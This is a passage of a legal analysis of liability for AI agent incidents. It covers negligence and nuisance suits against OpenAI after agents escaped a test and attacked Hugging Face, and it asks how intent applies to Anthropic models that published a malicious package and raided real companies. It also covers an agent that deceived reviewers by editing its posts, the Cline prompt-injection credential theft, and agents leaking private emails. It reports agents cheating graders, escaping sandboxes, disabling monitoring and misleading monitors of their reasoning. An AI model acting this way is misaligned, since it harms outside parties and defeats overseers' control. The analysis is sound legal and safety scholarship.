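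The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says its own alarm came first. The difference matters for breach of duty, but even by OpenAI's account, the alarm went off eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face.

California puts the length of the attack at roughly two and a half days, which fits the period from July 11 to 13. The attacks on outsiders lasted about four days if one includes July 9, when agents broke into another company's application on a cloud service called Modal. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face, while Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) referred to "thousands" on the board. OpenAI concluded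 that the agents were looking for answers to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both are cheating, and a negligence claim does not depend on which of the two the agents intended.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI stresses that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It calls the incident an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

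The flaw was new, but claimants only have to show that harm of that kind was foreseeable. By July 6 OpenAI knew that its agents had found one previously unknown flaw in this server, because it had reported that flaw to JFrog. ExploitGym was also meant to measure the ability to find unknown flaws. A company that tests whether a model can break into computers can hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable, though it may fairly say that it expected the test environment to contain the model.

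OpenAI also had older evidence. For about a decade, it has studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. After the incident, it reviewed its training records and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. In some cases, training had rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI says it found this in retrospect, so it may not have known at the time. Claimants would answer that the records were available and that a reasonable developer would have checked them before giving such a model a hacking test.

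The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general took this view in an August 3 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They wrote that OpenAI had been "on notice", citing press reports that an agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls and that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. Those reports relied partly on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own timeline. The letter will count in any later case because OpenAI can't claim that it was still unaware of the risk after receiving it.

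Some expert evidence favors OpenAI. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is a personal account by one of the outside investigators. If the attack surprised someone who studies these systems for a living, a jury might hesitate to find that OpenAI should have foreseen it. But OpenAI had seen the events of May, June and early July, which outsiders had not.

Other developers have had warnings too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. A developer's own published test results can also serve as a warning. If a developer reports that its model sometimes ignores access limits, and a customer's agent then does so, the developer will struggle to argue that the harm was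 unforeseeable.

A company that tests thoroughly and publishes the results gives future claimants evidence against it, while a company that never tests may seem to have less to explain. This gives companies a reason to avoid testing. Courts can reduce the problem by treating the failure to test as a breach in itself, but they would have to decide how much testing is enough.

### California's suit

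Alabama had signed the August letter, and on August 24 its attorney general went further and issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court will need to know what OpenAI counts as losing control to interpret that number. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026)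 lists other alleged targets, including the software library RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, and reports the state's claim that some agents reached employee records.

Although these allegations sound like negligence, Bonta has brought the case under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to clean air or an unobstructed road. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. The state says OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure sandboxes that it did not provide.

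Remedies probably explain the choice. Negligence damages compensate a victim for a past loss, and the agents hacked a company, not California. Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end ("abate") the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the alleged practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation. An injunction or abatement order could govern how OpenAI runs its next test. But states can also plead negligence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit that combines it with strict liability and public nuisance, though that case is about harm from ChatGPT, not escaped agents.

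OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. OpenAI's technical report had described the agents' actions as unintended. That is a good answer to an accusation of deliberate hacking, but a weaker answer to a claim of negligence, because most careless harm is unintended.

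The reply about other labs is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as a rare outlier. OpenAI could say that misbehaving agents are common and this disaster was rare. But if every major lab knew about the underlying problem, OpenAI had more reason to watch its own tests closely.

In a newsletter on November 22, Bonta repeated the accusation that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and there was no reported ruling on any of the claims.

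### Where the claims could fail

For private victims, the biggest obstacle may be the rule against recovering purely financial losses. In 2015 a leak at a gas storage site drove thousands of people in Los Angeles from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. The court worried that liability would otherwise have no sensible limit.

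Hugging Face is in a stronger position than those shops, since the agents entered its own systems. But much of its loss is probably staff time, new credentials and rebuilt servers, and courts disagree about whether tampering with data damages property. A business that lost sales because PocketOS's database was down would be in a position much closer to that of the Los Angeles shops. Courts make exceptions for parties with a special relationship, which a customer may be able to show but a stranger usually can't.

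Damages may also shrink if the victim was careless. OpenAI reports that the agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. But Hugging Face's users had exposed most of those credentials, and KQED compared the company's database to a bank vault, which implies that it was not left in the open. A jury would probably assign most of the fault to whoever let the agents out.

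There is also no settled standard of care for testing agents. Only a few companies run tests like these, and no court has yet ruled on what makes one reasonable. OpenAI can point to the practice of other labs, but industry custom is not a complete defence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs had none either, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

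Courts may instead look at what developers promise. California alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Breaking its own policy is evidence that a company was careless, but not proof, because the company may have promised more than reasonable care requires. OpenAI's new rules could become a benchmark in the same way. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, whereas on June 27 they let the run continue.

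The Unfair Competition Law fits internal testing poorly, because no consumer bought anything from the agents in the sandbox and Hugging Face's harm did not come from believing an advertisement. The claim is stronger when based on OpenAI's statements to customers and the public. The state has to prove that those statements were likely to mislead people, but not that any particular customer relied on them. A promise of constant monitoring may be specific enough to support the claim, while a general promise to take safety seriously may be too vague.

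The penalties depend on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts once, the total at $2,500 per violation is $200,000 for each defendant. If every misleading communication counts separately, the total could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after counting misleading communications this way.

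Courts are also divided over how far public nuisance reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance to the sale of lawful products. In such cases the product does harm after it has left the manufacturer's control. OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers, so its position is closer to that of a factory whose fumes drift over the neighbourhood, which is a traditional kind of nuisance.

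California's harder task is to show that the public shared the harm. Even a serious break-in at one company mainly harms that company. The state therefore relies on the other incidents and on the danger to anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. OpenAI will probably answer that it has already fixed the problem and left nothing for a court to abate. On September 25 it announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. Whether the risk continued after that depends on how well the new safeguards work, and Bonta says OpenAI has not given his office enough information to find out.

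## Malicious code: computer-crime law and the need to show intent

A company can be negligent even if nobody there meant any harm, but most hacking offences require mens rea, the mental state that makes an act a crime. For these offences, that generally means intending to get into a computer or knowing that one has no permission to be there. When an agent breaks in without orders, prosecutors may be able to prove the break-in from the logs but not find any person who had that state of mind.

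Anthropic's tests are useful cases because the company has published an account of what its models did and experiments on why they did it.

### The package that 15 outside systems ran

The incident Anthropic judged most worrying began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, the evaluation partner, built it around a fictional company. The prompt told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, under a name it expected the fictional company's systems to install.

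PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in closed environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked the firm's credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

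Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. When the vendors' scanners ran its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Three other incidents came from the same partner's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real and assumed this was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outsiders' systems and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the records.

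### From operational failure to recklessness

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends). It described the models' false belief about their surroundings as arguably reasonable. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. The September assessment called these faults biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing a task even when that could do harm).

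The accounts are more alike than the change of tone suggests. In September, Anthropic still thought a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, but it no longer accepted the model's mistake as an excuse.

Its main evidence came from resampling. Researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen and let it continue from there many times. If new evidence changes what the model writes but not what it does, its stated belief is probably not driving its actions.

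This is roughly what happened with Mythos 5. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload. The share of continuations in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

More direct interventions worked better. When researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between.

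So the model responded to a direct statement or a new order, but hardly at all to evidence it had to weigh for itself. "Reckless" seems a fair word for that. But the method is limited because each continuation starts from a record that already contains bad behaviour, which may make more of it likely, and because Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results.

The research model's good behaviour also looked less reassuring after further testing. When researchers replayed the moment at which it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when its instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, an option it did not have in the real test, it always did so soon after its original target went offline.

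### Why written reasoning is weak evidence of knowledge

A prosecutor trying to show intent would benefit from a diary in which a human suspect had written that the plan was wrong if the target was real. Mythos 5 produced a similar statement in its chain of thought, but a chain of thought differs from a diary in ways that make it hard for either side to use.

A model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its behaviour, and it may also justify a course the model is already following. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only 1% that way. The model could recognise these signs but seldom did so once it had a plan.

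Asking the model directly doesn't settle the matter either, because its answers vary with when and how it is asked. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of its answers were yes shortly after it settled on the upload, but almost none were by the time it published the package. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

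Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the steps where the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, one tool picked up a signal that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can be made up. It trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers more, since researchers have more experience interpreting them.

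A model's written reasoning can also mislead the people or software checking it. Anthropic ran new monitors over the old records and found that monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too.

Mythos 5 probably knew the truth in the sense that it could recognise it when it was in plain view. The evidence is too mixed to say whether it held that belief in mind while acting. A court would have to decide which of these counts as "knowing" before it could use the experiments, and the answer would matter only if the model's knowledge counted in law at all.

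### What the statutes require

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and its British counterpart is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Both require a mental element for the access or act, and sometimes another for the harm.

| Offence | State of mind about the access or act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | None |
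| US: computer fraud | Knowing access without authorisation | Intent to defraud |
| US: sending harmful code | Knowingly causing its transmission | Intent to cause damage |
| US: reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| US: damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None |
| UK: unauthorised access (section 1) | Intent to secure access, knowing it is unauthorised | None |
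| UK: impairing a computer (section 3) | Knowing that the act is unauthorised | Intent or recklessness |

The American offence of sending harmful code requires someone who knowingly caused the transmission and intended damage. Mythos 5 transmitted harmful code in the malicious package, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the package existed. The entry into the vendor's database is a better fit for the offence of obtaining information. The vendor's password made the entry possible, but a leaked password doesn't give anyone permission to use it. This offence also requires someone to have intended the access.

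Recklessness seems to be the way to avoid having to show intent. In American criminal law, it generally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company might meet that standard if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and ran it on a hacking task with some connection to the outside world. They are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a firm that advises companies on this kind of legal risk.

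This description of the risk is convincing, but it covers only half of the offence. The statute punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. A person who was reckless about the damage is therefore guilty of this offence only if they also accessed the computer intentionally.

The same difficulty weakens the precedent they rely on. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread through the early internet and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He had not meant to cause the crashes, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law then required intentional access, not intentional damage. But Morris had designed his program to get into other people's computers, whereas Anthropic had asked for an attack on a company that did not exist.

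In another of their cases, a remote software update by Porsche allegedly damaged a customer's car. A federal court in Georgia let the claim go forward in 2021. Porsche had not meant to break anything, but it had chosen to send the update.

Victims can also sue under the American statute, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must still prove one of the violations, including its mental element. Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim whose complaint is that a company built or trained a model badly has to sue under another law.

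British law would probably lead to the same result on the Anthropic facts. It may seem stricter, since section 3 extends to someone who causes an act to be done and requires only recklessness about the result, but the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised. A tester who believes that the agent is attacking a dummy target does not know this. Since 2003, English courts have also required that a reckless defendant actually noticed the risk. The British Act gives victims no right of their own to sue.

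### Whose mind counts

Intent would be easiest to show for the model itself, at least for Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. But these statutes apply to people, companies and other legal entities, and no court has treated a model as one. Even if a court did, the defense could argue that Opus 4.7 believed it had permission. That argument would have some support, because the model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it did not have permission.

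Prosecutors usually convict a company by proving an employee's state of mind. Under American federal law, a company answers for a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, but someone at the company must have committed the crime. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes three scenarios. If a user orders an agent to hack, the user has the intent and the agent is merely the means. If the user gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills, the dispute will be about how foreseeable the intrusion was. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, criminal intent becomes very hard to prove.

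The Anthropic tests don't clearly fit any of these. Staff told the model to hack an imaginary company and let it choose the method. They also told it that it had no internet access, but they didn't forbid it to use the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic now asks partners to write such limits as instructions. Because the tests lacked them, it is hard to call the model simply disobedient, but leaving them out didn't amount to ordering an attack on a security vendor.

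Prosecutors may also try to prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness. Under the standard the US Supreme Court set in Global-Tech, a 2011 patent case, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Someone who switched off a monitor because its warnings had become awkward might meet that standard, but someone who left a test unwatched because they never thought to watch it would not.

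Prosecutors could also argue that the company as a whole had the required knowledge. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. This approach suits large developers, where one team studies the model's behavior and another runs the servers. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier published reports on its models, so somebody there knew about the tendency. But nobody knew about the open connection, so combining the employees' knowledge would not show that the company knew about it.

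OpenAI is more exposed to liability. By the time it resumed testing in July, different employees had learned that agents had reached the internet and that other agents had taken over an internal server. Their combined knowledge might amount to conscious disregard of a risk, but it isn't an intention to enter Hugging Face. Courts have been much less willing to combine different employees' partial intent than their partial knowledge.

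English law makes it harder to attribute intent to a company. Traditionally, prosecutors have had to prove the offence against someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". Parliament relaxed this rule in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud, so that proving the offence against a senior manager is enough. An engineer on night duty would be too junior under either rule.

Former prosecutors disagree about how much the need to show intent would hinder a case. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Michael Zweiback says that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Kiran Raj thinks that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies", a view that the wording of the statute supports.

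Political priorities may matter as much as legal doctrine. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally, but the order did not change what makes access illegal. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, a group that would include none of the developers discussed here.

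Civil courts have already focused on the company running an agent rather than on the agent itself. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts with their consent. A federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, largely because Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. An appeals court suspended the order, and the appeal was still pending in late July. An explicit notice to stay out makes it much easier to prove that a company knew its agent was unwelcome. Neither the security vendor nor Hugging Face had any reason to send such a notice before the attack.

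### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs create risks but have no intentions in the legal sense, so a rule that depends on intent will fail to cover harm whenever a program replaces a person. They propose an objective standard like the one in negligence, which doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The law might treat a program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or it might require the people who design and deploy it to reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

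Their underlying principle is that handing a job to a machine should not reduce anyone's duty. This principle is attractive, and it would avoid much of the argument over what Mythos 5 believed. A court would look instead at the unchecked connection, the missing limits in the prompt and the lack of live monitoring.

Ayres and Balkin take their main examples, defamation and copyright, from civil law, and their approach is harder to apply to criminal punishment. A criminal conviction carries a judgement that the defendant knowingly did wrong, and courts are reluctant to convict without proof of that. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed a threats conviction that rested on how a reasonable person would have understood the defendant's words. If foreseeability were enough for computer crime, the law would treat a company with one badly configured test like a company that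 hired people to break into computers. Negligence law can already hold the careless tester liable without a criminal conviction.

AI agents can arguably form intentions, since they plan, pursue goals and change course when someone tells them that a target is out of bounds. Courts look for much of this when they infer intention from conduct. But an agent's intentions would mostly help to explain its own behaviour. They would not mean that anyone at the company had the same intentions, so there would still be a case for judging companies by their precautions, at least where the claim is for damages.

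### The suit brought by LASST

A California case may test whether a court will find that a company had the required mental state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on Penal Code section 502, the state's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", a term that covers viruses and similar code.

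The phrase "causes to be accessed" helps LASST, since OpenAI undoubtedly set the agents running. LASST's problem is the word "knowingly", which California's Penal Code defines as knowing the relevant facts, whether or not one knows that the conduct is illegal. OpenAI could not escape liability by saying it had misread the law, but it can say that it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face.

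According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint alleges that the agents acted knowingly, and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. As evidence of the agents' knowledge, it quotes reasoning in which one agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". This evidence is vivid, but it has all the weaknesses of a chain of thought, and it helps only if the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's. To prove the claim about employees, LASST will need to show more than that they missed warnings. The complaint also cites California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, which removes a defence but does not prove what anybody knew.

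LASST may lose before a court considers any of these questions. Section 502 lets the owner of the computer or data sue, and LASST owned neither. It therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on violations of other laws but requires private claimants to have lost money or property. LASST claims it lost staff time because its employees spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the attack.

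That argument has a precedent. In 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna on the basis of diverted staff time. But the work had to serve a mission the association already had and be separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably argue that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work, or that the briefings were preparation for the lawsuit. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed an AI-safety advocate's suit against OpenAI for lack of standing (Midpage, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025), but federal courts apply a different test. California's attorney general, who has brought a separate suit under the same competition law, doesn't have to show a loss.

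LASST is seeking an injunction but no damages. Part of the order it requests would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. That wording might not cover another break-in that OpenAI failed to notice. It would be more effective against a company that had seen warning signs, and such signs are accumulating. According to Boone, the state alleges that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

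OpenAI has called the Hugging Face incident serious and the suit "completely without merit", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says that LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not. Press coverage from the first days of the case reported no ruling.

### When the tester opens the connection on purpose

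The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of accident with Claude Mythos 5 between July 25 and 28, 2026. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most it could do. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, summarising the institute's report, says no agent escaped its sandbox.

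The agent chose a real open-source project, researched its maintainer and invented accounts that appeared to support its proposals. It then messaged real people, urging them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. When a human reviewer challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff contained the agent within about an hour. GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended the agent's account and helped warn the people affected.

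The institute chose the risk when it let the model use the live internet, although Anthropic had a share in the decision because it supplied the model without its usual filters. The institute's testers knew about the connection and misjudged what the agent would do with it, whereas the Anthropic tests went wrong because of a connection that nobody knew about. The institute was therefore closer to conscious risk-taking than Anthropic was, although it had a public reason for the test and its monitoring worked quickly.

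Criminal liability still looks unlikely. Persuading someone to run code is not the same as breaking into a computer, and an attempt to commit an offence generally requires intent. The agent briefly reached an outsider's isolated test system, but an offence under section 1 of the British Act would require that someone at the institute knew this access was unauthorised. Under English law, a government department generally cannot be prosecuted, though individual officials can be. The clearest breach may be contractual, since GitHub confirmed that the agent's activity violated its terms, but that offers little remedy to the people who received the messages.

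### When an outsider plants the instructions

Prompt injection, by contrast, involves a person with criminal intent. In February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised release of Cline, a widely used AI coding tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. The release had about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is not malware, but the attacker could have delivered malware the same way.

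Cline used an AI agent running on Claude to sort bug reports from the public. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that text planted in a report could hijack the agent and expose the credentials for publishing new releases. He warned Cline on January 1 and published the finding on February 9 after getting no useful reply. Cline then fixed the weakness quickly, but a publishing credential stayed valid. Khan concluded that someone else had already used the technique to steal it.

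Guilt is easy to establish for the attacker in this case, and the practical obstacle is finding that person. Someone who tricks an agent into opening a system intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Under American federal law, a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly is as guilty as if they had. This holds even though the agent acts independently, just as it would if the attacker had tricked a night porter into unlocking a door.

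Cline committed no computer crime on these facts, because it did not want anyone to enter its systems or its customers' machines. But there are grounds for a negligence claim, because Cline chose to let strangers write to an agent that could reach valuable credentials and left that arrangement in place for more than five weeks after Khan's warning. The people who installed the update took no comparable risk, since they were only keeping their software current.

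The planted text may instead reach a user's own coding agent, which then installs hostile software on the user's machine or passes it to others. A user who lets an agent read web pages and install programs without asking has accepted a risk that a confirmation step would have reduced. That may be careless, especially on an employer's network, but it is not hacking, because the user neither intends the intrusion nor knows about it. The developer also chose whether the agent asks for confirmation by default, and it is much better placed than most users to know how often planted instructions succeed.

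## Privacy breaches: who owes the duties of data protection

A data-protection case starts by establishing who was in charge of the personal data. That party owes certain duties whether or not anyone there meant any harm, whereas a computer-crime prosecutor starts with an act and looks for someone who intended it. The data-protection approach suits cases involving agents, because agents often disclose information without being told to. It works less well when an agent takes data that nobody had decided to collect, since it may then be unclear who was in charge of that data.

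### Controllers, processors and their duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. It covers any information about an identifiable person. A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer. An AI agent can be neither, because both roles require a person, company or public body. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish regulator AEPD, describes agents as "means" of processing, the same category as a database.

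Controllers must collect data for specified purposes and use no more of it than those purposes require. Both rules are harder to follow when an agent's task is open-ended. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has warned that organisations may define their purposes too broadly to accommodate general-purpose agents. For example, "helping staff with their work" is probably too vague to count as a specified purpose, because it would let an agent read almost anything.

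Controllers and processors must also take security measures appropriate to the risk. This resembles the standard of care in negligence, except that the controller has to prove its security was adequate. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, though it also held that a successful attack doesn't prove the security was inadequate. Putting the burden of proof on the controller helps victims, who seldom have access to an agent's logs.

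A controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. Because the 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, a company that never checks its agents' logs may not have to notify anyone for months, although its failure to check may itself violate its duty to keep data secure.

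To get compensation, a victim must show a breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link between them. Damage can include a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data. A controller escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty specific to processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. When several parties are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. Fines are harder to impose because the regulator must show that the controller acted intentionally or negligently, though not that any manager knew of the breach.

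The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities, such as keeping an address book. The Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. In 2003, under an earlier version of the rule, it held that Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, could not rely on the exemption for a web page she had written about her colleagues, because anyone on the internet could read it.

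### Agents that obeyed strangers

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, describes in detail how agents come to disclose private information. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with the open-source software OpenClaw, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner it was supposed to serve, its own virtual computer and access to a shared chat server, and could rewrite its own instructions. The testers were volunteers from the lab and its collaborators.

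One tester accused an agent of violating privacy, received an apology and then claimed to be running out of time. The agent handed over a list showing the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the tester. It then supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

The disclosed social security number came from a mailbox the researchers had prepared. They invented an owner called Danny and planted bank and medical details in ordinary correspondence, including a request for a refund on some shoes. A tester claimed to be working with Danny on an urgent project and asked for a list of recent emails, then for their contents. The agent sent everything unredacted, and when the tester asked it to check for omissions, it found more. Another agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner because the request seemed suspicious, but disclosed the owner's private email address in its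 refusal.

The agents also turned down many requests. They refused to forge a sender's address, alter a bank account number in a stored email or pass hidden instructions to other agents. Two of them rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over a chat account. However, they confirmed their decision by asking that same account.

In many of these cases, the agents seem to have paid much more attention to whether a request looked harmful than to whether the requester was entitled to the information. Data protection depends heavily on entitlement. Forwarding an email at its owner's request is harmless, but doing so for a stranger may be a serious breach. Shapira and colleagues say that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else.

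Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be responsible for the deleted email setup: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software and the model provider. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". At a minimum, they want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve. Their conclusion about responsibility is too pessimistic for data protection, at least when a company runs the agent, because the GDPR makes the company a controller before anything goes wrong.

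A single leak proves that such leaks can happen, but case studies can't show how often, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate a rate. The testers were experts looking for weaknesses, and the agents were prototypes with few restrictions, so a commercial product with narrower permissions might do much better. The results also don't show which model is safer, because the testers did not give both models the same requests. In a legal dispute, the study would be most useful as evidence that firms had been warned before they gave an agent unrestricted use of a mailbox.

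### A medical email sent to a stranger

Suppose a travel insurer lets an agent read and answer its claims mailbox. The underlying model runs on the provider's servers, and an employee is supposed to review the agent's replies. A stranger posing as a hospital billing clerk asks for the full correspondence about a customer's claim, supposedly to match an invoice. The agent forwards it, including details of the customer's heart condition.

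The insurer is the controller, because it chose the agent and decided to use the mailbox in this way. It probably broke its security duty, since nothing checked who the recipient was and the agent could send health data outside the firm without approval. The GDPR also requires a specific justification for disclosing health data, and the insurer had none. The insurer must notify the regulator and, because the details are medical, probably the customer too. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice held that an outsider's attack does not automatically release the controller from liability. The controller must prove that its own failings did not contribute to the damage. The insurer would struggle to prove this, because requiring approval before health data leaves the firm is a cheap precaution.

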